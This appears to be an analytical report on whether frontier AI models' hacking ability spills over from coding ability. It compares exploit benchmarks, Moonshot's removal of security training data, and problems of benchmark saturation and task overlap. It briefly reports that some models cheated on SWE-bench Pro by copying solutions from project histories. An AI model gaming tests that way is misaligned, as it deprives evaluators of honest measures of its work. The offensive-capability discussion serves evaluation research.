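The odds of a full Firefox exploit rose more than elevenfold from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. If Anthropic's account of the training is right, general improvements can greatly raise a model's exploit skill, and a company that only wants its model to program better may also make it much better at hacking.

But Opus 5 and Mythos 5 also show that two models can be close in coding and far apart in hacking. Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding weaknesses, yet it produced far fewer full Firefox exploits. On OSS-Fuzz, it took complete control of 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. The gap doesn't appear in every kind of attack. AISI found the two models about equally good on its simulated corporate network. The difference in exploit skill could come from security training that Mythos 5 received and Opus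 5 didn't, or from another difference in how Anthropic built them, such as size.

The evidence for spillover depends heavily on the word "deliberately", because Opus 5, like Mythos Preview, could have picked up exploit skills from ordinary debugging exercises. If Anthropic was still suppressing cyber ability in Opus 4.8, some of Opus 5's gain would come from ending that suppression, and the effect of general training would be smaller than it looks.

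### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects at once. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company found the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as this training increased. The company attributed the improvement to security content in the general training data and security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises.

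Because Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, it removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. To measure the effect, it compared the resulting model with a version trained with the security material included. Moonshot built the test from recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on servers. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code that the model supplies.

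Constantin (2026) reported the cyber scores below in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The coding scores are from Moonshot's in-house test of long programming tasks.

| Model | Exploit test (cyber) | Kimi Code Bench 3.0 (coding) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 | 55.95 |
| K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5 | – |
| K3.1 Pro, security data removed (released) | 81.0 | 61.2 |

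Removing the data raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19.0%. This supports separability because it suggests a developer can lower a model's hacking ability by changing its training data.

The same numbers support strong spillover, because most of the gain in exploit skill didn't depend on the security data that Moonshot removed. With that data, the score rose 57.2 points above Kimi K3's. Without it, the score rose 47.7 points, which is 83% of the full gain, or 73% when measured in log-odds.

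The test may be too small to show that the removal had any effect. Moonshot's scores for the three versions, and the 85.7% it gave DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, exactly match 7, 19, 17 and 18 successes out of 21 tasks. If the test does have 21 tasks, the model solved only two fewer after the data was removed, which could easily be chance. The released model's lead over Kimi K3 would be ten tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The evidence is therefore stronger for spillover than for separability.

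However, the removal may have had a larger effect than the test could detect. A version that solves about 90% of the tasks can't score much higher, and the gap between the two versions might have been larger on harder exploits.

Moonshot would also need coding scores for both versions to show that the removal did not weaken the model's coding. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company kept the model's general coding skills, but neither AsiaOne nor Maier gives a coding score for the unfiltered version. The released model is clearly good at coding, but the unfiltered version could have been better. By Moonshot's figures, the released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

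The spillover doesn't seem to come from coding skill alone. From Kimi K3 to the released K3.1 Pro, the odds of success rose 1.24-fold on Moonshot's in-house coding test and 8.5-fold on the exploit test. For Mythos Preview, a moderate improvement at each step of an attack could explain a large jump in complete exploits. For K3.1 Pro, the same calculation with ten steps requires the odds of success at each step to rise at least 2.5-fold, much more than the coding gain. Training in other subjects may have taught the model to persist with long tasks or use tools better, which may have helped more with exploits than with the coding test.

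The filtered model probably retained some security knowledge, because K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3 and filtering the later training would not erase what K3 had already learned. The experiment measures the effect of adding more security data to a capable model, and provides little evidence about a model trained on none.

Maier writes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. That is hard to reconcile with the security tasks used in reinforcement learning, which reward a model for succeeding at security work whatever the company's aim.

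Outsiders can't check the comparison because the exploit test is unpublished. They can run the released version on other cyber tests, but they would also need the unfiltered version to measure the effect of the removal.

### Models trained mainly to fix bugs

Training a model on coding alone tests more directly whether coding skill produces cyber skill. The CyberGym paper tested three open 32-billion-parameter models that other researchers had specialized for SWE-bench-style bug fixing. The models did well on SWE-bench for their size, but none reproduced more than 2% of CyberGym's vulnerabilities.

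This suggests that practice at bug fixing doesn't carry over automatically, even to another task that starts from a code repository and a written description. But the scores don't show how much the practice helped, because that depends on each model's score beforehand. A rise from 0.5% to 2% would be a fourfold improvement and still leave a very low score. Small models may also lack an ability the task needs, such as keeping track of a long investigation, in which case better coding would make little difference.

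The result is compatible with the large spillover in Opus 5 and K3.1 Pro. Their developers trained much larger models on a broad range of tasks, whereas the three open models practiced only fixing bugs. If the exploit gains came from general reasoning and persistence, broad training could improve hacking even though bug-fixing practice alone did little.

### Kimi K3 and the distillation hypothesis

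A developer could also unintentionally improve one skill more than the other. Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro's predecessor, matched leading American models on Moonshot's coding tests but trailed them on exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation could be the reason.

On this hypothesis, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to imitate a large number of Claude's answers. Anthropic's filters let ordinary programming requests through but block advanced attack requests, so those answers would include plenty of good code but few exploits. Kimi K3 would have learned Claude's programming skill without much of its hacking skill.

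Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable in this way, but the allegation is unproven. The Decoder's main evidence for the hypothesis is the gap between Kimi K3's general and cyber scores. It also points out that the institutes tested the American models with their filters off, which revealed skills that someone using the public products could hardly have copied.

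Refusals probably don't explain the weak exploit scores, because CAISI reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development. Other alternatives to the filter explanation are harder to dismiss. Moonshot's coding results may overstate the model's ability, and Kimi K3's exploit score was close to what its general capability index predicted. The Decoder also reports that Kimi K3 lags well behind the leading models in math, which cyber filters can't explain because they would not have kept math answers out of the training data.

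The timing also makes it less likely that Fable played a large role. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July, which left only a few weeks to collect outputs and train on them. Moonshot could have collected answers from older Claude models over a longer period, but Anthropic introduced its new cyber safeguards only with Opus 4.7 in April. Earlier answers would have been less thoroughly filtered, so they would do less to explain a gap in cyber skill.

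Kimi K3's strengths and weaknesses within cyber don't settle the matter either. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that, in one part of the testing, the model did relevant vulnerability research but didn't turn it into a demonstrated attack. Distillation from a teacher whose exploits were filtered out might explain this pattern, but it can also arise without distillation, since Opus 5 was also much better at finding weaknesses than at exploiting them. Moreover, Fable's filters blocked both vulnerability discovery and exploit development, so a model that learned mainly from Fable should have been weak at both.

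Irregular also found that Kimi K3 was a more reliable attacker over long sessions than the open-weight models Irregular had tested before. Kimi K3 kept track of the state of an attack, read the output of its tools correctly and recovered from failed approaches. Distillation could explain this, because ordinary programming sessions teach the same skills and the filters would let those sessions through. Moonshot's own reinforcement learning is an equally plausible explanation.

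K3.1 Pro provides some evidence against the hypothesis that Kimi K3 was weak at exploits because it had seen too few examples of security work. If that were the cause, further training without such examples should not have helped much, yet the version without security data went from 33.3% to 81.0% on Moonshot's exploit test. Kimi K3 may have needed more reinforcement learning rather than more examples of attacks. This inference depends on Moonshot's unpublished test and on how thoroughly Moonshot removed the security data. Running K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench under the conditions the institutes used for Kimi K3 would show whether the gain extends beyond Moonshot's test.

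## Tests on which leading models reach the maximum

The unfiltered K3.1 Pro scored about 90% on Moonshot's exploit test, which left little room for higher scores. Many cyber and coding tests have the same problem. Once the leading models come near the highest attainable score, the test is saturated and no longer shows which of them is better or by how much.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They divide the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models' scores on a test by its standard error, which gives a ratio R. (They calculate the error as if a test of n tasks had only √n, so that very large tests don't dominate.) Their index, exp(−R²), is close to 1 if chance could explain the whole gap and close to 0 if the models are clearly separated. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had high or very high saturation.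 Older tests were more saturated, but keeping the test data private made little difference.

The saturation index can be high while scores still have room to rise, as happened on SWE-bench Verified. Five leading models released between September 2025 and early February 2026 scored 80.9%, 80.8%, 80.0%, 77.9% and 77.2%. Their index is 0.91, which counts as very high saturation. In April, Mythos Preview scored 93.9% and Opus 4.7 scored 87.6%. If they replace the bottom two models, the index falls to 0.14. Akhtar and colleagues call a plateau like the earlier one stagnation, meaning that the top models have similar scores but have not reached the test's limit. They concede that stagnation is hard to tell apart from having reached the limit, because evaluators rarely know where the limit is.

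### Why the maximum can be below 100%

A model can't reach 100% if some of the tasks are faulty. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such tasks from an older test, but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks.

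The most common fault was hidden tests that require details missing from the task description. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. Other tests check for extra features. One task describes a single bug, but its tests also cover two others.

If those 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, the highest attainable score would be about 84%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it solved at least 50 of the 82. It may have remembered the solutions. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all three reproduced the official fix or the exact wording of the description for some of them. However, Anthropic checked for copied solutions and found that they could explain at most 3.5 points of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6. A capable model might also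 use a project's conventions to guess what the tests require.

Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) reports that OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation on July 8. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a second audit, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. The best score had already reached 80.3%, above the roughly 70% that would be possible if every broken task were unsolvable.

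Some faults raise scores instead of lowering them. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro judged that 9.4% of its tasks had tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' histories. Subtracting the share of faulty tasks from 100% therefore gives only a rough estimate of the maximum score.

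Epoch AI had to estimate the maximum scores for the tests in its cyber index. It found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions were too vague to identify the intended flaw, so it set that test's maximum at 95%. Epoch AI suspects the real maximum is lower, because the instructions don't make clear that the model must trigger the described flaw and no other. When any crash counts as a success, leading models score over 95%.

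Epoch AI set the maximum for ExploitGym at 65%, the midpoint of the developers' estimated range. The maximum is below 100% because nobody had checked that each of the 898 vulnerabilities lets an attacker run code. GPT-6 Astra's score of 42.4% is nearly two-thirds of that maximum. The maximum may have changed since, because Anthropic's September system card for Mythos 5.1 describes a version with 869 vulnerabilities.

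### Why equal gains can look unequal

New tests often have the opposite problem, with every early model scoring near zero. On ExploitBench, all the models that Anthropic compared could reach or trigger the bugs, but none older than Opus 4.6 got any further. The older models surely differed in ability, but their scores on the later stages don't reflect this. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that scores of zero or 100% seldom mean complete inability or total mastery.

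The table uses the logistic curve that CAISI and Epoch AI use to show how much these limits matter. It gives the expected score at each level of ability relative to the test's difficulty.

| Ability minus difficulty | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 1.8 | 4.7 | 11.9 | 26.9 | 50.0 | 73.1 | 88.1 | 95.3 | 98.2 |

Going from 0 to 1 adds 23 points to the score, but going from 3 to 4 or from −4 to −3 adds only 3. On a test with 100 tasks, a 3-point rise near the top is barely larger than its standard error of 2.5 points.

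Suppose a new model gains one unit in both programming and hacking. If the coding test is easy for it and the cyber test is hard, its coding score might rise from 95% to 98% while its cyber score rises from 50% to 73%. Hacking would seem to have improved much more, although both skills improved equally.

Scores on a test can also go from the minimum to the maximum in a single step. AISI's Zero Energy range simulates a well-secured company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). That is a large improvement, but the range can't measure how large. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with any true success rate above about 78%, and Sol's failures show only that its rate was low.

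### Two opposite effects on a correlation

Among current leaders, a maximum score weakens the correlation between cyber and coding results. Suppose that every leading model is exactly as good at hacking as at programming, that ability varies with a standard deviation of 0.4 units, and that each test has 100 tasks. If the average score is 50%, the differences in ability spread the scores by about 10 points and chance adds about 5. The expected correlation between the two tests is then

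10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.80

If the average score on both tests is 95%, differences in ability spread the scores by only 1.9 points and chance adds 2.2, so the correlation falls to 0.43. If only the coding test is that easy, the correlation is 0.59, even though the underlying abilities are perfectly correlated in all three cases.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked alike at first because many of the cyber tests used to compare them were close to saturated, according to Epoch AI. But on ExploitBench, which was less saturated, Mythos Preview reached an average of 9.9 of the 16 capabilities and GPT-5.5 reached 5.5, as gentic.news reports.

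When a sample spans many generations of models, the same limits strengthen the correlation. In a hypothetical sample, five old models have abilities that average 3.5 units below the difficulty of both tests, and five new ones average 3.5 units above it. Within each group, cyber and coding ability vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The two abilities have a correlation of 0.92 only because the new models are better at both. When abilities are converted to percentage scores, the old models score around 4% and the new ones around 96%, which shrinks the differences within each group and raises the correlation to about 0.99. Yet among the new models, the coding score does not help predict the cyber score.

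A weak correlation among this year's leaders and a nearly perfect one since 2023 could thus both come from the limits of the tests.

### Which tests still separate the leaders

The table shows which tests still had room at the top in late 2026. Scores are percentages.

| Test | Recent scores of leading models | Still useful for comparing leaders? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cyber) | Mythos Preview 100 | No |
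| CyberGym (cyber) | Mythos Preview 83, Opus 4.8 79 | Hardly |
| Firefox, full exploit (cyber) | Mythos 5.1 98, Mythos 5 88 | Hardly |
| ExploitBench, full exploit (cyber) | Mythos 5.1 54, Mythos 5 32, Opus 5 24 | Yes |
| ExploitGym (cyber) | GPT-6 Astra 42 | Yes |
| FrontierCyber (cyber) | GPT-6 Astra 38, GPT-5.6 Sol 15 | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Mythos Preview 94 | No |
| SWE-bench Pro (coding) | Best score 80 | No, because of faulty tasks |
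| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | Kimi K3.1 Pro 66, GPT-6 Astra 58 | Yes |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | Fable 5.2 49, Opus 5.5 46, Fable 5.1 32 | Yes |

After Mythos Preview got a perfect score on Cybench, Anthropic concluded that the test is no longer informative enough about leading models. Two months earlier, it had called the test saturated in the Opus 4.6 system card, according to aiworld.eu. The Firefox test was useful for even less time. Opus 4.6 produced full exploits in 0.8% of its attempts in February, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 98% in September.

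One part of a test can stop separating models while another part still does. In Anthropic's September results on OSS-Fuzz, Mythos 5.1 found a weakness in 78.7% of trials, about as often as Mythos 5 and Opus 5. But it took complete control of 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. The flat discovery scores could reflect a limit of the test or a temporary limit of the models.

Irregular, a security testing company, also saw GPT-5.5 solve all of its short, single-skill challenges, according to *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 still scored differently on the longer attacks in CyScenarioBench. Irregular's newer FrontierCyber test uses real, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. The model gets a goal but no hint about where or how to attack, according to *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security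 Benchmarks*.

### Replacing the tests at different times

Researchers replace saturated security and coding tests at different times, which can make one skill seem to stall. In the six months before OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. On the newer SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% over a partly overlapping eight-month period. Claude models rose from 29.8% to 66.6% on CyberGym between September and February. A chart of CyberGym and SWE-bench Verified would make hacking seem to improve much faster than programming, even though SWE-bench Pro shows large gains in programming too.

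This weakens one piece of evidence from the Claude releases. Opus 4.6 nearly doubled its predecessor's odds of success on CyberGym, but both models scored about 81% on SWE-bench Verified. If a model without inside knowledge can reach only about 84% on that test, Opus 4.6 had little room to improve. But it also gained only 1.4 points on SWE-bench Pro, where it scored 53.4%, so a limit on scores can't explain the whole difference.

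The pattern can reverse when software researchers switch to a harder test. Coding scores then start low and climb steeply, while scores on the older cyber test flatten. Both fields changed tests in 2026. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February, and by September Anthropic had retired CyberGym because it was saturated. A chart that joins scores from successive tests mixes changes in the models with changes in the tests.

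New tests can also make the two fields look more alike than they are. Lewis notes that designers choose tests that can separate current and near-future models. If designers in both fields do this, the newest cyber and coding tests will usually both be in the range where scores rise fastest as models improve. Scores on both will then climb quickly, even if one skill is growing much faster than the other.

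### Remedies and what they assume

If success follows a logistic curve and the maximum score is known, converting scores to log-odds (the logit scale) makes equal gains in ability look equal at any level. For a score s and a maximum M, the odds are s/(M − s). The table shows how much the odds of success on CyberGym rose with each Claude release under three different maxima.

| Assumed maximum | Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview |
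|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | ×2.5 | ×1.9 | ×2.4 |
| 95% | ×2.5 | ×2.0 | ×2.9 |
| 85% | ×2.8 | ×2.4 | ×11.5 |

Mythos Preview's gain looks ordinary if the maximum achievable score is 95% or higher, but enormous if it is 85%. Nobody has shown that the maximum is as low as 85%, but it is possible given Epoch AI's doubts about 95%. The finding that Mythos Preview improved no faster than earlier models at reproducing vulnerabilities is therefore less certain than it appears from the raw scores. Log-odds are also undefined for scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so they can't be used for Mythos Preview's result on Cybench.

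Rank correlation requires only that better models tend to score higher. It ignores how far apart the scores are, so bunching at the extremes matters less. In the example of five old and five new models, the expected rank correlation is about 0.76 instead of 0.99, which is still high because every new model outranks every old one. Near the maximum, though, many of the ranks are due to chance, and models that all score 100% tie.

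Item response theory can link an old test to its replacement if some models have taken both. Their scores show how much harder the new test is, which puts both tests on one scale. Without such models, an evaluator has to connect the two tests through other tests. Epoch AI's index works this way, on the assumption that every test has a curve of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Lewis doubts this assumption and argues that without it, the scores establish only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

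Linking also depends on the assumed maximum. Epoch AI found that any maximum of 50% or more for ExploitGym gave similar results, but the best model at the time had solved only 17% of the tasks. Astra's score of 42.4% would be 85% of the attainable score if the maximum were 50%, and 61% if it were 70%.

Two recent papers describe attempts to get more information from saturated tests. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) estimates models' abilities from transcripts of tasks they solved. Comparing these transcripts in pairs predicted the abilities of 16 recent models better than a baseline did, though the advantage shrank on tasks that more of the strongest models had solved. The method assumes that how a model solves an easy task shows how well it would do on a hard one.

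*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) gives models credit for beating the reference solution. On ALE-Bench, where answers aren't simply right or wrong, the official score separates the top ten models into three tiers. All ten fall into one tier if models get partial credit up to the reference solution but none beyond it. The three tiers return if models get credit only for the margin by which they beat the reference.

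Models that capture every flag in a test can still differ in how cheaply or quickly they do it. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, argues in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that future tests should measure how much effort or money an attack takes. This would change how models are ranked. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview got further than GPT-5.5, but gentic.news reports that Mythos Preview's test run cost $36,428, about twelve times as much as GPT-5.5's.

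## Tasks that count as both cyber and coding

Two tests can give a misleading correlation if they require nearly the same work, even when scores on both are well below the maximum. If a physics exam and an engineering exam both consist mostly of calculus, the same students will do well on both, but that wouldn't show that studying physics makes anyone a better engineer. This problem is called construct overlap, which means that two tests with different names partly measure the same skill.

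Overlap, where the same tasks count as both cyber and coding, and transfer, where practice at one skill improves another, both raise the correlation between cyber and coding scores. It would be transfer, for example, if training on bug fixes made a model better at getting through an unfamiliar network, where there is no program to repair. Only transfer supports the claim that coding skill produces hacking skill. An evaluator can reduce overlap by removing the shared tasks, but this would not eliminate transfer.

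### A bug fix and a crash

SWE-bench and CyberGym look quite similar in design, despite their very different names. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 problems from Python projects, and OpenAI later selected 500 of them for SWE-bench Verified. The table compares a typical SWE-bench task with a typical CyberGym task.

| | SWE-bench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|
| Code supplied | Python project, 438,000 lines on average | Usually a C or C++ project, median 387,000 lines |
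| Text supplied | A user's report, 195 words on average | A description of the flaw, median 24 words |
| Required output | A change to the code, 33 lines on average | An input, from a few bytes to over a megabyte |
| Grading | Tests that failed before the change must pass, and other tests must still pass | The input must crash the old version but not the repaired one |

In both cyber and coding tasks, an AI agent searches a large codebase from the command line, and the evaluator runs code to grade its answer.

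SWE-bench and CyberGym have similar grading rules. Every SWE-bench task has at least one hidden test that fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. A CyberGym answer must likewise make the old version fail and leave the repaired one running. The coding test most similar to CyberGym may therefore be SWT-bench, which supplies the same material as SWE-bench but requires the model to write the tests instead of the fix. Comparing models on SWT-bench and CyberGym would keep the form of the task similar and change mainly the security content.

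Wang and colleagues, who developed CyberGym, describe how an agent triggered a flaw in the way a program reads one kind of image file. In the first four of the nine steps they show, the agent searched the source code for the function named in the flaw's description and read how it handles the format. A programmer fixing the same flaw would start the same way. The agent then examined a sample image and altered it until the program crashed, which the programmer would not need to do.

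Wang and colleagues accept that CyberGym "can be seen as a coding benchmark", but they distinguish it from SWE-bench. SWE-bench often needs only a local change, whereas a CyberGym input has to get from the program's entry point to the faulty line. Once the model has found the right place, adding a missing check takes a line or two, though the official repairs in CyberGym have a median length of seven lines. To trigger the flaw, the model also needs an input that gets through all the processing before that line.

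The second difference is that the model has to reason about the running program's memory as well as its source code, as in exploit development. In *SEC-bench*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain that most of the flaws in their collection need inputs that are correct to the byte. CyberGym's results fit this explanation, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only about 10% of the time when the known triggering input was longer than 100 bytes.

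Ordinary coding tools seem good enough for CyberGym. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in two general coding scaffolds and two built for CTF puzzles, and all four had similar success rates.

### From patching to cyber ranges

Other security tasks overlap with bug fixing to varying degrees. The order in the table is a judgment based on how the tests are designed, not a measurement.

| Security task | What the model receives | What it must produce | Overlap with bug fixing |
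|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Source code and details of a flaw | A code change | Nearly complete |
| Vulnerability reproduction | Source code and a description | An input that triggers the flaw | Large |
| Vulnerability discovery | Source code only | An input that triggers any flaw | Moderate |
| Exploit development | A known weakness, usually with source code | Control over the program | Moderate, plus memory-level reasoning |
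| Reverse-engineering CTF | A program without its source code | A flag | Small |
| Cryptography CTF | An encryption scheme and its output | A flag | Small, mostly mathematics and short scripts |
| Cyber range | A foothold on a network | A series of attack steps | Small, mostly command-line work |

A single capture-the-flag (CTF) score can average over tasks that overlap with coding to very different degrees. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) lists forensics, web security and attacks on compiled programs among its CTF categories. Two evaluators could get different correlations with coding just by choosing different mixes of categories.

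The overlap also depends on how much help the evaluator gives. *SEC-bench* supplies a crash report that often contains hints about which files and functions to read. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) criticizes earlier security tests for supplying material that may reveal how to find the flaw. It instead has models audit very large systems.

Patching is the cyber task that overlaps most with coding. In one *BountyBench* task (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a web application lets a user delete another user's project. A successful repair added one condition to a database query. *BountyBench* checks that the application still works and that the original attack now fails, much as SWE-bench checks a bug fix.

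BountyBench also shows how coding tools affect each kind of task. It tested two models in their developers' coding products, which have special tools for reading and editing files, and again in a custom scaffold that only relays commands. The agents had up to three attempts at each of 40 patching tasks and 40 exploit tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks they solved.

| Model | Scaffold | Patching | Exploit |
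|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI's Codex CLI | 90.0 | 47.5 |
| o3 | Custom | 35.0 | 37.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Code | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Custom | 60.0 | 67.5 |

Compared with the custom scaffold, the coding products raised patching scores by 55 points for o3 and 27.5 for Claude. On exploits, o3 gained 10 points and Claude lost 10, but each change amounts to only four tasks and could be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tools for editing files help a model repair code but don't necessarily help it attack. The comparison is imperfect because Claude used extended thinking only in the custom scaffold, and o3 refused more often in Codex CLI, which may have hidden part of its gain on exploits.

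Patching and exploit scores correlate at only 0.12 across all eight agents in the study, but at 0.80 among the five that used the custom scaffold. Five agents are too few for a precise figure (the 95% interval runs from −0.28 to 0.99), but the scaffold evidently matters a great deal. An evaluator who tested some models in coding products and others in a plain scaffold could conclude that patching and exploit skills are almost unrelated.

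### Cyber tasks inside coding tests

Coding benchmarks can also include cyber tasks. METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describes its tasks as covering skills for research or software engineering. But METR also describes the suite as primarily software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, without giving the share of each.

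Cyber tasks were especially common at the lengths that mattered most in 2025. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, notes that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, although the best models' horizons were in that range for most of the year. Only six took two to four hours, and most of those were CTF puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks and none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which pulled its estimated horizon down to 59 minutes. The post suggests, as a guess, that Anthropic had avoided training the model on cyber tasks. Whether or not that is right, a company could have raised a model's "software" horizon considerably by training it on CTF puzzles.

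This creates a part-whole correlation, in which a score correlates with a total partly because it is included in the total. Suppose that cyber tasks make up a share w of a coding suite, and that the suite's cyber and software parts have equal spread and a correlation of ρ. The whole suite's correlation with the cyber part is then

[w + (1 − w)ρ] / √[w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)ρ]

If a quarter of the suite's tasks are cyber tasks and the two skills are unrelated, the formula gives a correlation of 0.32 instead of zero. If the true correlation is 0.70, it gives 0.82. A separate cyber test would not measure exactly the same thing as the suite's cyber tasks, so the inflation would usually be smaller.

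For Terminal-Bench, shared tasks probably raise the correlation only slightly. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks in 16 categories, one of which is security, according to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026). If the categories were equally large, security would make up about 6% of the test, and a true correlation of 0.70 would be measured as 0.73.

METR's suite is a bigger concern because so few tasks determine the horizon at any given time. AISI cites the similarity between its cyber doubling time and METR's as further evidence that autonomy is growing in both fields. If cyber ability has grown more slowly than coding ability, the cyber tasks in METR's suite may have hidden part of the difference. METR (2026) later added 73 tasks and more than doubled the number that take at least eight hours, so the suite may no longer rely on a few CTF puzzles. METR publishes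 its results, so other researchers could remove the cyber tasks and recalculate the trend.

Some tests don't clearly belong to either field. NL2Bash requires a model to turn a plain-English instruction into a shell command. Epoch AI includes it in its cyber index because security work often uses such commands, whereas *TerminalWorld* (2026) lists it among tests of general command-line ability. Peters drew on both NL2Bash and METR's short software tasks to write the shortest tasks in a suite for measuring cyber horizons. The cyber and software trends could therefore look alike partly because the shortest tasks used to measure them are similar.

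### Whether the correlation falls as the overlap falls

If cyber and coding scores correlate because their tests overlap, cyber tests that involve less coding should correlate less with coding scores. For example, patching scores should follow bug-fixing scores closely, while scores on cyber ranges should follow bug-fixing scores only loosely.

*CyberGym-E2E* measures patching and discovery separately, which makes part of this check possible. In the patching test, the model receives a crash report and an input that triggers the flaw. In the discovery test, it receives only the code and must find and trigger any flaw. The table combines these results with Anthropic's own results for the same Claude models. The last two columns show the factor by which the odds of success rose at each release.

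| Test | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 77.2 | 80.9 | 80.8 | ×1.25 | ×0.99 |
| Patching (cyber) | 77.4 | 82.3 | 84.1 | ×1.36 | ×1.14 |
| CyberGym reproduction (cyber) | 29.8 | 51.0 | 66.6 | ×2.45 | ×1.92 |
| Discovery (cyber) | 18.1 | 24.9 | 39.7 | ×1.50 | ×1.99 |

At both steps, patching improved about as slowly as bug fixing, while reproduction and discovery improved faster. The contrast was clearer for Opus 4.6, whose odds of success roughly doubled on reproduction and discovery but hardly changed on patching. We would expect this if patching is mostly a coding test and the other two tasks also depend on something else.

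The scores of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 may not be directly comparable, because the benchmark grew from 615 tasks to 920 before its developers tested Opus 4.6. More than half of Opus 4.5's end-to-end runs also hit a $10 spending limit, which lowered its discovery score. SWE-bench Verified may have had little room left for improvement. A lack of room is less likely to explain the patching result, because GPT-5.4 scored 87.1% on the same test that Opus 4.6 took.

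In CAISI's tests, scores for porting programs to another language correlated more closely with scores on CTF puzzles (0.97) than scores on the two coding tests did with each other. Porting a program has little in common with solving a CTF puzzle, so overlap between the tasks can't explain this alone. General ability or a shared skill, such as using a command line, must account for much of the correlation.

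*SEC-bench* doesn't show a split either. Lee and colleagues ran three models in three coding scaffolds on 80 vulnerabilities, once to patch them and once to trigger them. Across the nine combinations, the two scores correlate at 0.84. The combinations aren't independent, since each model and scaffold appears three times. The highest triggering score was only 12.5%, so most triggering scores were too close to zero to distinguish the models well.

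The tasks least like coding are often the hardest, which is a general problem for the overlap test. In *SEC-bench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet patched at most 34% of the 200 flaws and triggered at most 18%, although it solved over 60% of SWE-bench Verified. Scores near zero weaken a correlation, so a fair comparison needs low-overlap and high-overlap tests of similar difficulty.

### Whether coding models choose secure code

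Choosing the safer of two functions should be a high-overlap task, since it only requires reading source code. In *TOSSS*, Damie, Makhanu and colleagues (2026) had 14 models choose between versions of functions from before and after real security fixes. They gave each model 500 pairs in C or C++ and 500 in Java. In one version of the test, they asked only which function the model preferred, and in the other, they asked which was more secure. Random guessing would score 0.5.

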